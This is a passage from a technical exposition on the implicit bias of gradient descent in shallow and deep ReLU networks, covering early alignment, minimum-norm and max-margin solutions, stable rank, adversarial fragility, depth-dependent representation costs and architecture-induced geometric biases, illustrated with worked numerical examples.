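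With balanced units, the minimum-norm network has a sharpness of 0.14, while the network with one unit per example has a larger norm but a sharpness of 0.02. This is another case of a flat network memorising data on a sphere. Both networks are stable at any ordinary step size, so the starting weights determine which one gradient descent reaches.

### Units turn first and grow later

In 2022, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved that gradient flow from very small weights can reach the minimum-norm fit. For each unit, let D be the average over the training set of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))xᵢ, counting only examples on which the unit is active. Gradient flow then follows

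dv/dt = D·w and dw/dt = v·D.

If |v| = |w| at the start, this remains true throughout, and v keeps its sign.

The speed at which w changes direction does not depend on its length. The length of w grows at most exponentially, at rate |D|, so a unit that starts at size ε needs about ln(1/ε)/|D| time to become large enough to affect the output. When ε is tiny, the unit finishes turning long before then, which is called early alignment.

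During alignment the network's output is still almost zero, so the errors nearly equal the labels. Consider a unit with a positive output weight. On examples where the unit is active, w·xᵢ rises if the label is positive. If the label is negative, w·xᵢ falls until it reaches zero and the unit becomes inactive on that example. On inactive examples w·xᵢ cannot change, because no other example's gradient has a component along xᵢ. The unit can therefore lose active examples but not gain them. It ends up pointing along the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the positive examples on which it was initially active.

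Suppose at least one positive unit starts active on every positive example, and at least one negative unit on every negative example. These units have the largest |D| for their sign, so they grow fastest. In the example with 100 inputs, the combined squared length u of the leading positive units follows

du/dt = 2·0.071·(1 − u/7.07)·u,

which is slow exponential growth that levels off once the positive labels fit. (The theorem excludes exact ties between the two signs, so one label would have to differ slightly.)

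If the network fits the positive labels first, its parameters come close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. The loss barely changes until the negative units have also grown. It then falls to zero exponentially fast. As ε goes to zero, the end point of training approaches the minimum-norm interpolator.

Boursier and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs on a line, −0.5 and 2, with labels −1 and 1. A constant second coordinate of 1 acts as the bias and makes the two inputs orthogonal. Gradient descent with 60 units stayed near the first saddle for about 5,000 steps and left the second around step 11,000. A straight line with slope 0.8 would fit both points. The minimum-norm function follows that line between the points, but its slope halves to 0.4 outside them. For this function ½|θ|² is 1.34, compared with 2 for the line, so small weights do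 not always favour a linear function, even when one fits the data.

The theorem requires a unit that starts active on every example of its sign. With 50 positive examples, a random unit has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of being active on all of them, so the network would need around 10¹⁵ units. Boursier and colleagues show that this condition is also necessary for reaching the minimum norm. The starting weights must also be tiny, of order e^(−cn)/√K for n examples and K units, although experiments with larger weights still seemed to end at a minimum-norm fit.

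### Moderate width: one unit at a time

Fitting the labels takes far fewer units than reaching the minimum norm. Each example only needs one unit that has the right sign and starts active on it, and a random unit meets both conditions with probability 1/4. For 100 examples, 33 random units are enough to cover every example with probability above 99%. Dana, Bach and Pillaud-Vivien proved in 2025 that a width of order log n is enough to fit n examples exactly. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues proved the same year that training misses the minimum norm with high probability when the width is below about 2ⁿ.

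What does training reach in between? Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, describe the whole path in the limit of vanishing initial weights. One can compute it without training the network:

1. For each unit, list the examples that have the same sign as its output weight and on which it starts active.
2. Give each unit a progress of 0. Its weights have size ε^(1−progress), so they stay negligible until the progress reaches 1.
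3. Let each unit's progress rise at rate |D|, where D now includes only the examples on its list that no unit has fitted yet. Time is measured in multiples of ln(1/ε).
4. When a unit reaches 1, it switches on. In the limit it jumps at once to the size that fits all the remaining examples on its list, and then stops moving.
5. Remove those examples from every other list. The other units turn towards what they have left and grow more slowly, but they keep their progress.
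6. Repeat until no unit has anything left to fit.

For instance, suppose a network has three positive units and trains on four orthogonal inputs, all labelled 1. Unit A starts active on examples 1, 2 and 3, unit B on 3 and 4, and unit C on 4 alone. Their rates are √3/4, √2/4 and 1/4. A switches on at time 2.31 and fits its three examples. B's progress is 0.82 by then, and because it has only example 4 left to fit, it continues at rate 1/4 and switches on at time 3.04. C has only reached 0.76 by that time, and it stays at zero because no examples are left to fit. The final squared norm is 5.5, whereas a single unit active on all four examples would have reached the minimum of 4.

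B would have lost to C if each unit's progress had been reset after a jump and C had then been given a small random lead. Progress instead carries over from one jump to the next, which is one of the two main difficulties in the proof. The other is that a newly growing unit may still respond to examples that are already fitted, so the proof has to show that it does not worsen their fit.

Town and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network with six units on 64 orthogonal inputs. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped at the predicted times.

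The final norm stays moderate because each new unit is active on about half of the remaining examples of its sign. If the 50 positive examples were fitted in groups of 25, 13, 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the 50 negative examples in the same way, the squared norm would be about 61. The minimum is 28, and using one unit per example would give 200. Town and colleagues proved that ½|θ|² is at most 5(√n₊ + √n₋) times the largest label, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. For labels of similar size, this bound is within a constant factor of the minimum.

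The bound applies to very large datasets. It requires the logarithm of the width to grow more slowly than m^(1/8)/log m, where m is the smaller of the two label counts. There is no norm guarantee for widths between that limit and 2ⁿ. The bound also does not determine how the norm falls as the network gets wider, although the norm must reach the minimum at exponential width.

### Why the result needs assumptions on the data

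Shamir and Vardi (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no other measure of size can describe where gradient flow ends on every dataset, even for a single unit f(x) = max(0, w·x) that starts at w = 0.

Their example has three inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, c, c), with labels 16, 18 and 0. The first two labels force w = (5, −1, s). The third input then gives c(s − 1), so for any positive c the exact fits are those with s at most 1, and the shortest has s = 0. But the value of s that gradient flow reaches depends on c:

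| c | Final s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

Early in training, the first two examples push the second entry of w above zero, which makes the unit active on the third example. That example's label is 0, so the third entry of w starts to fall. Later the second entry moves towards −1, the unit switches off on the third example, and s keeps the value it has at that point.

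Suppose that training always ended at the exact fit with the smallest value of some function R(w). The same weight vectors fit the data exactly for every positive c, so R would have to be equally small at the end points for all these c. Rotating and rescaling the data extends this to every other w, so R would have to be constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0, and minimizing it would not rule out any exact fit.

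This cannot happen with orthogonal inputs, because training on the first two examples does not change whether the unit is active on the third. Strictly increasing activations also avoid the problem. A single unit with such an activation never stops responding to an example, and if it fits the data, it ends at the exact fit closest to its initial weights.

The impossibility result concerns exact descriptions. Shamir and Vardi proved that if a single ReLU unit starts at zero and reaches an exact fit, its final weight vector w is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits. Gradient flow never increases the distance from w to any exact fit w*. Since w starts at zero, it ends within |w*| of w* and therefore at most 2|w*| from zero. In the example with c = 5, the final w is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest exact fit.

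When a unit's output weight is also trained, they found that a fixed R can express only the balance |v| = |w|. This result depends on an assumption about where training ends, which they supported with simulations. Since one unit is a special case of a wider network, no fixed norm can be the exact rule for all two-layer ReLU networks and all datasets. A rule that depends on the data could still work, but it has to be simple to be informative. Otherwise, one could define R as 0 at the point training reaches and 1 elsewhere.

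### Regression when inputs are only nearly orthogonal

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, from March 2026, covers random, nearly orthogonal inputs with arbitrary labels bounded away from zero. For one positive unit, it proves that the set of active examples is fixed after a single step. Examples with positive labels stay active and those with negative labels become inactive, so the rest of training is linear regression on the positive examples. With one positive and one negative unit, each unit stays active only on the examples whose labels match its sign.

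The end point is close to the minimum-norm solution but not equal to it. For inputs with squared length about d, the distance between the two is of order √(n₋/d) for the positive unit. This distance goes to zero as d grows, but the relative gap does not shrink, because the minimum-norm weight vector itself has a length of order √(n₊/d).

The exactly orthogonal case shows where the gap comes from. If one unit starts just above zero on all 100 inputs and the step size moves each prediction halfway to its label, the first step takes w·xᵢ to about −0.5 on the negative examples. It stays there because the unit is now inactive on them. On those examples, w·xᵢ is zero in the minimum-norm solution, and gradient flow would also have stopped at zero. The final weight vector is about 12% longer than the minimum-norm vector, and the distance between them is half the minimum-norm vector's length. The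 theorem assumes a step size large enough for this overshoot to matter.

The main theorems also assume that the output weights are fixed and that every unit starts active on every example. With random initialization, a single unit that starts inactive on a positive example may never fit it. The paper's partial extension to more units assumes that they start active on separate groups of examples.

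### Classification and the widest margin

For classification with labels of −1 and 1, the exponential and logistic losses lead to a more general theory. Without biases, multiplying all the parameters of a two-layer network by β multiplies its output by β². Growing weights therefore make its predictions more confident without changing any predicted class. To compare networks regardless of weight size, we scale the parameter vector θ to length one and define the margin as the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) on the training set. Maximising this margin is equivalent to minimising ½|θ|² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

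Gradient flow moves towards wide margins because the loss weights each example's contribution to the gradient by roughly e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ)). As the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) dominate the gradient, so training mainly increases those values. Once the logistic loss falls below (ln 2)/n, the direction of θ converges to that of a KKT point of the margin problem, as it does for data on a line.

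On the 100 orthogonal inputs, the margin problem has the same solution as regression, a two-unit network with a squared norm of 28. But the network with one unit per example, which has a squared norm of 200, is also a KKT point. So convergence to a KKT point does not rule out memorising in plain ReLU networks, even when the inputs are orthogonal.

This ambiguity disappears for leaky ReLU units, which compute max(z, γz) for some γ between 0 and 1 and so never switch off. Frei and colleagues studied two-layer networks of these units with fixed output weights of equal magnitude. For nearly orthogonal inputs, they proved that the margin problem has exactly one KKT point, which is its global minimum, and that gradient flow converges to its direction from any initialization. At this point, all units with positive output weights have the same weight vector a, and all units with negative output weights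 have the same weight vector b, so the weight matrix, with one row per unit, has rank at most two, however wide the network is. Every training example also has the same margin.

The boundary between the two predicted classes is therefore a hyperplane, even though the network's output is nonlinear in x. With equal numbers of positive and negative units, the output is positive exactly when the activation at a·x exceeds the activation at b·x. Since the activation is strictly increasing, this is equivalent to (a − b)·x > 0. The hyperplane's margin may not be the largest a linear classifier can achieve, but it is within a factor of 2/(1 + γ) of the largest. The argument for a linear boundary fails for plain ReLU, because the network then outputs zero wherever a·x and b·x are both negative.

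Whether this bias helps depends on the labels. If the data form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, one per class, a linear boundary is the best possible. If there are four clusters at ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, with the first pair labelled 1 and the second −1, every linear classifier is wrong half the time. In that case, when d is large enough compared with n and the clusters are not too far from the origin, gradient flow fits all the training labels but still ends with a 50% error on new data, wherever it starts.

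### Low rank in finite time

Convergence in direction can take extremely long, so it is useful to know what happens earlier in training. The rank of the weight matrix is a poor guide because tiny leftover weights can keep it high. Researchers instead use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is at most the ordinary rank, and negligible directions barely affect it.

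For a smoothed leaky ReLU and a small enough random initialization, Frei and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent lowers the stable rank of the weight matrix from the order of its smaller dimension to a constant, and that it stays bounded afterwards. The stable rank drops because the first step gives every unit's weights a large component along the same vector, Σ yᵢxᵢ, which outweighs their small initial values.

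Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, removed the smoothing. They kept the output weights fixed and analyzed the weight matrices of the positive and negative units separately. For leaky ReLU, the stable rank of each matrix tends to 1, as it does under gradient flow. The gap shrinks only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it. For plain ReLU, they proved that the stable rank stays below a constant, and on exactly orthogonal data it is about 2.

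A rough calculation shows why the stable rank is about 2. Each positive unit starts active on a random half of the positive examples and stays active on them. When the trained weights are written as combinations of those examples, each coefficient is about equally likely to be zero or some common value c. The squared coefficients average c²/2. The average coefficient is c/2, so the direction shared by all the units accounts for c²/4, or half of the total. The other half is spread over many weaker directions, so a stable rank of 2 does not mean that the units point in only two directions. Kou and colleagues also proved that all examples approach the same margin. They did not prove that gradient descent reaches a KKT point, because the direction of the weights might in principle never converge.

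Small starting weights also lower the stable rank on real images, where the theorems do not apply. Frei and colleagues trained ReLU networks of 512 units on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With the default initialisation, the stable rank never fell below 74. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it dropped to 3.25. Training and test accuracy were essentially the same in both cases.

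### The cost to robustness

Networks with wide margins in parameter space can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. The 100 orthogonal inputs show how a preference for small weights can lead to this vulnerability.

Two inputs with opposite labels are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so a classifier could in principle tolerate any change shorter than about 0.71. The minimum-norm network computes max(0, a·x) − max(0, b·x), where a is the sum of the positive inputs and b the sum of the negative ones. Moving a positive input a distance of 0.1 in the direction of b − a changes each of the 100 coordinates along the training inputs by only 0.01, but the two units add up these changes, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Any further movement flips the predicted class. The same change works for every positive training input.

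Giving each example its own unit barely helps unless the unit also has a bias that sets its output to zero when the dot product is small, as in 2·max(0, xᵢ·x − ½).

| Network | Squared parameter norm | Shortest change that can flip a label |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared units | 28 | 0.10 |
| One unit per example, no biases | 200 | 0.14 |
| One unit per example, with biases | 447 | 0.71 |

The most robust network has by far the largest weights, so a search for small weights leads away from it.

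Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, every KKT point of the margin problem has this weakness at those inputs. Their result covered only the training inputs and required fewer examples than coordinates. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) avoided both limits by assuming that the data form k clusters. Only the cluster centres have to be nearly orthogonal, and each cluster can contain any number of examples.

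For data in k clusters, about k examples, up to logarithmic factors, are provably enough for gradient flow to end at a network that classifies new inputs well, provided it reaches a small training loss. This holds at any width, so extra units don't hurt generalization. But the network is not robust to small changes in its input. The clusters are a distance of order √d apart, where d is the input dimension, and some two-layer ReLU network tolerates changes of that order, while a much smaller change flips the prediction of the network that training reaches. This smaller change depends only on the distribution of the data, so an attacker can find it without knowing the particular input or the trained weights.

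Earlier work by Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust networks need many more parameters than are needed just to fit the data. Frei and colleagues show that extra parameters are not sufficient, because training can still produce a fragile network when a robust one exists.

The assumptions on the clusters are strict when the clusters are wide. If the centres are exactly orthogonal and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, the condition allows only four clusters in ten million dimensions. If the standard deviation is 1/√d instead, the condition allows more than 1,700 clusters in a million dimensions.

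## Deep networks

A deep network feeds the outputs of one layer of ReLU units into another layer, and most of the two-layer arguments fail there.

The inputs to the second hidden layer are the outputs of the first, so their arrangement depends on the weights. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative, so orthogonal inputs usually end up less than 90 degrees apart. In a very wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases, the angle becomes about 71 degrees. Training changes the outputs further, so the weight function g, half-space depth and the angles between inputs, which are fixed for the first layer, can change at every step for later layers.

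Kinks are also harder to trace back to units in deep networks. Take the tent T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T twice gives a sawtooth with two peaks and kinks at ¼, ½ and ¾. One hidden layer of four units can represent it, and so can two hidden layers of two units each. In the deeper version, a single second-layer unit makes the kinks at both ¼ and ¾. The theorems for one hidden layer add up a separate penalty for each unit's kink. This no longer works when one unit can make several kinks and the same function can be built with different numbers of layers.

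### Batch functional dimension

*Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) avoids this difficulty by considering only the outputs on a fixed sample. For n inputs and a network with one output, these outputs form a point in n-dimensional space. As the parameters vary slightly around θ, the point moves over a surface whose dimension Grigsby and colleagues (2022) call the batch functional dimension. This dimension equals the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The n-by-n matrix of tangent kernel values at θ has the same rank, so if the dimension is below n, a small step cannot change all the outputs independently.

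The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·max(0, wx − b) + β, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2.

| Inputs on which the unit is active | Possible outputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | three equal numbers | 1 |
| Only 0 | the last two are equal | 2 |
| Only 2 | the first two are equal | 2 |
| All three | three points on a straight line | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | a rise or fall that slows down | 3 |
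| 1 and 2 | a rise or fall that speeds up | 3 |

The network has four parameters, but its one rescaling limits the dimension to 3.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that the same result holds for ReLU networks of any depth. For a fixed sample, the parameter space splits into finitely many open regions, apart from a set of measure zero. Each region has a constant dimension and a constant activation pattern (which hidden units are active on which inputs). Different regions have different patterns, so the pattern determines the dimension for almost every parameter setting. Reordering or rescaling units does not change the dimension.

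Depth adds another way to lose dimensions. The outputs of the first hidden layer are never negative, so a unit in the second hidden layer with only negative incoming weights and a positive threshold b outputs zero for every input. Its incoming weights then don't affect the network's output on any dataset. A first-layer unit with non-zero weights, however, is active for some inputs.

The tiny network also shows why training might favour low-dimensional pieces. Its three outputs cannot switch between rising and falling, so it cannot fit the labels 0, 1 and 0. Its closest fits are (0, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 0), which both lie on two-dimensional pieces at the edge of the three-dimensional ones. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues call this effect geometry-induced implicit regularisation. They support it with a schematic example and experiments but do not prove it.

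The argument is weaker when the network can fit the labels exactly. For example, one three-dimensional piece contains an exact fit to the labels 0, 1 and 3. For large classifiers, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues reply that the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, and that training may be unable to reach an exact fit from its starting point.

### Dimensions measured on handwritten digits

They trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width on 6,000 MNIST images, using SGD with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 256. At width 30, the network has 25,720 parameters, but its dimension is at most 25,630 because each of the 90 hidden units has one rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. The network classified every training image correctly from epoch 120, but the dimension on those images kept falling over the 3,000 epochs of training. The dimension fell more gently on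 20,000 test images. On 20,000 Gaussian inputs, it started at the maximum and ended at 24,769.

As the width increased from 1 to 85, the gap between the dimension on the training images and the maximum grew. The test error still fell, from 10.1% at width 12, where the network already fitted every training label, to 5.8% at width 85.

Training may not account for all of this gap. The 6,000 images have ten outputs each, so the dimension on them cannot exceed 60,000. From width 65, this limit is tighter than the one from the parameters. Some border pixels are also black in every MNIST image, so the first-layer weights attached to them cannot affect the outputs. Both limits would also apply to an untrained network.

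The fall during training is better evidence because the images and the width stay the same. But a computer can only count directions whose effect exceeds some numerical tolerance, so some directions that drop out of the count may have weakened without disappearing.

Two further experiments made the task harder. Adding noise to the pixels brought the dimension on the training images close to the maximum, which is partly expected because the noise makes the border pixels vary. Replacing up to 4,500 of the 6,000 labels with random ones raised the test error from 8% to 73%, although the networks still fitted every training label. At width 30, the dimension rose with the first 500 random labels and then levelled off. The increase was clearer at widths 50 and 60.

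These results suggest that the dimension varies with the complexity of the learned function, but Bona-Pellissier and colleagues do not prove a theorem connecting the dimension to the generalisation gap. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) determine the largest dimension an architecture can reach, but do not show which dimension training produces.

### What weight decay measures in a deep network

Two function-space theories from 2026 measure the size of a deep function, and they can disagree completely. Ongie and Parhi extend the cost that favoured the tent on a line. For networks with L layers of weights, the representation cost R_L(f) is the smallest value of

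(1/L)·(|W₁|² + … + |W_L|²)

among all networks of any width that compute f. Here |W|² is the sum of the squared entries of a weight matrix, and the biases do not count. As with the variation norm, functions that networks can only approximate get the corresponding limit.

Doubling a function multiplies R_L by 2^(2/L), so R_L raised to the power L/2 scales like a norm. But Ongie and Parhi proved that it is not a norm when there are more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs. For example, the functions (max(0, x₁), 0) and (0, max(0, x₂)) each have R_L = 1. Ongie and Parhi's bounds give a value of exactly 2·(½)^(2/L) for their average, which is 1 for two layers, 1.26 for three and 1.41 for four. Under a norm, an average can never be larger than both of the functions being averaged. Deeper networks with weight decay therefore penalise outputs that respond to several directions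 more heavily than outputs that respond to one.

As depth goes to infinity, the cost becomes a kind of rank. For linear networks, it converges to the rank of the matrix that the network computes. For ReLU networks, Jacot proved that the limit lies between the largest rank of the function's Jacobian at any point and the smallest width a hidden layer can have while the network still computes the function exactly. Ongie and Parhi extended the lower bound to functions that finite networks can only approximate.

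For a network with a single output, both numbers are 1 for every nonconstant piecewise linear function. The tent and the needle therefore have the same limiting cost, although their costs are very different on a two-layer network. Any preference between them comes from differences in R_L that vanish as layers are added.

A third layer enlarges the set of functions with finite cost. For example, the pyramid function has an infinite variation norm but a finite cost with three layers. Nobody knows whether a fourth layer enlarges the set further.

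### Deep variation spaces

In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) build functions one layer at a time. They start with linear functions whose weights and biases are bounded, apply ReLU to them, and take weighted sums whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to at most 1. Each further layer applies ReLU to the functions from the previous step and takes such sums again. The norm of f is the smallest factor by which the final set must be scaled to contain f. This is a true norm, and for ReLU it equals the path norm, which is computed by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adding up the products, for the network representing f that makes this total smallest.

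The two measures can differ greatly, as they do for the tent map applied ten times, which is a sawtooth with 1,024 straight pieces and slopes of ±1,024. Its total slope change is about 2.1 million, so the squared weights of a two-layer network computing it must sum to at least 4.2 million. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each can compute it with squared weights that sum to only 286, because each layer doubles the slope, while weight decay adds the layers' squared weights instead of multiplying them.

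Depth does not reduce the deep variation norm in the same way. For functions of one variable, Nakhleh and Nowak proved that depth enlarges the set of functions with norm at most 1 by at most a constant factor that does not depend on the number of layers. The sawtooth's norm therefore stays above a fixed fraction of its two-layer value, however many layers the network has. They also deduced that in any number of dimensions, deep functions with a small norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any line. Whether depth makes it easier for a trained network to oscillate rapidly therefore depends on which measure training keeps small.

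Neither theory shows that gradient descent without an explicit penalty keeps its measure small. Ongie and Parhi study the minimisers of a loss with weight decay, whatever algorithm finds them, and prove that hidden layers of width N² are enough to reach the minimum for N examples. Nakhleh and Nowak prove a similar result for fits found by penalising their norm. The closest results on training are the KKT-point theorems of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, which also cover deep ReLU networks without biases, but only for classification losses. Unlike the weight function g, neither measure depends on where the training inputs lie.

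### Replacing one training example

*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic stability to study whether a network would generalise if training did find the smallest weights that fit the data. A method is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example barely changes its predictions, and such methods generalise under mild assumptions. This kind of stability is unrelated to the sharpness limit 2/η.

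They consider networks without biases that fit labels of −1 and 1 exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. They proved that the whole network is stable under three conditions:

- Some network whose weight matrices all have |W| at most B fits the data, and B does not grow with the number of examples.
- The trained network has a layer k whose weight matrix is close to rank one.
- The part of the network before that layer is stable when one measures its output along the layer's dominant direction.

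A rank-one layer passes on a single number t. Without biases, the later layers can only multiply t by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. To fit the labels, these constants must turn the values of t for the two classes into 1 and −1. If one example is changed and the network is retrained, the later layers may have completely different weights, but they must do nearly the same thing to t. The smallest-weight condition also keeps t away from zero, because a tiny t would need large weights in the later layers.

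If the early part changes by at most ε and layer k has rank exactly one, the final output changes by at most a constant times (1 + B^(2L−k+1))·ε. With B = 2 and k = 2, the factor 1 + B^(2L−k+1) is 513 for five layers and about 524,000 for ten. The guarantee is therefore weak for deep networks unless B is close to 1.

El Harzli and colleagues also showed that a stable early part is not enough to make the whole network stable. They constructed a case in which the early part is stable but no low-rank layer follows it. Replacing one training example then changes the minimum-norm network's output by more than a fixed amount, with a probability that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

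The theorem assumes that the network already has the smallest weights. El Harzli and colleagues cite the gradient-flow theorems above in support, but those theorems only guarantee convergence to a KKT point, which is not necessarily the minimum that the proof requires. They also assume the low-rank condition, motivated by earlier theory and experiments on trained networks.

### A boundary that ResNet18 often misses

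Rotating all the training inputs does not essentially change how a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights learns. Rotating the first layer's weights in the same way cancels the effect at every step of gradient descent, and the rotated starting weights are just as likely as the original ones. A convolutional network lacks this symmetry because it treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones.

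Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, found that whether a network generalises can depend on the plane in which the classes differ. They placed two classes on two concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space, and filled the remaining directions with Gaussian noise. A wide enough fully connected network with one hidden layer learned the circular boundary in any plane. ResNet18, a standard convolutional image classifier with 18 layers, seldom did so when two random orthogonal directions defined the plane. It instead lowered its training loss by using the noise in the other directions, which does not help on new data.

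To explain this, they took the derivative of the output with respect to the input, multiplied it by its own transpose, and averaged the result over random starting weights to get a matrix G. The eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are the input directions to which untrained networks of that architecture respond most.

For example, a network with three inputs, a convolutional filter with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and average pooling has the output ½(θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃). The eigenvalues of G are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0, and the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (1, −1, 1). Moving the input in that direction never changes the output, whatever the weights are. ResNet18 has small eigenvalues rather than zero ones, so its output can depend on the corresponding directions, and how much it does depends on training.

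Movahedi and colleagues proved that G starts as a multiple of the identity in fully connected ReLU networks, so no direction has an advantage at the start. They also showed that when gradient flow begins, the change in G is approximately proportional to S, the covariance of the data, for wide two-layer ReLU networks with many inputs, and to GSG for wide linear convolutional networks with pooling. In the convolutional networks, variation in the data along a direction with a small eigenvalue of G therefore has little influence on the network. These theorems cover only the start of training in simple models. The geometric invariance hypothesis, which extends the pattern to the rest of training and to other architectures, is a conjecture.

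Experiments on small images support it. Movahedi and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to a single direction in the input. Two convolutional networks (LeNet and ResNet18) and a vision transformer all fitted the training labels, but their test accuracy was lower for directions with small eigenvalues of GSG. With Gaussian inputs that varied almost equally in every direction, a fully connected network generalised equally well in all of them, while the other three still did better in the directions that G favours. ResNet18 showed this preference at every step size from 0.001 to 1.

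Longer training can weaken the effect on the training set. ResNet18 had trouble fitting random labels when the inputs varied mostly in directions with small eigenvalues. It did fit them when given more examples, and therefore more training steps, but the difficulty returned when Movahedi and colleagues enlarged the batches to keep the number of steps constant. The architecture seems to slow learning in these directions but not prevent it, so the function a network learns from a given dataset depends on both its architecture and how long it trains.
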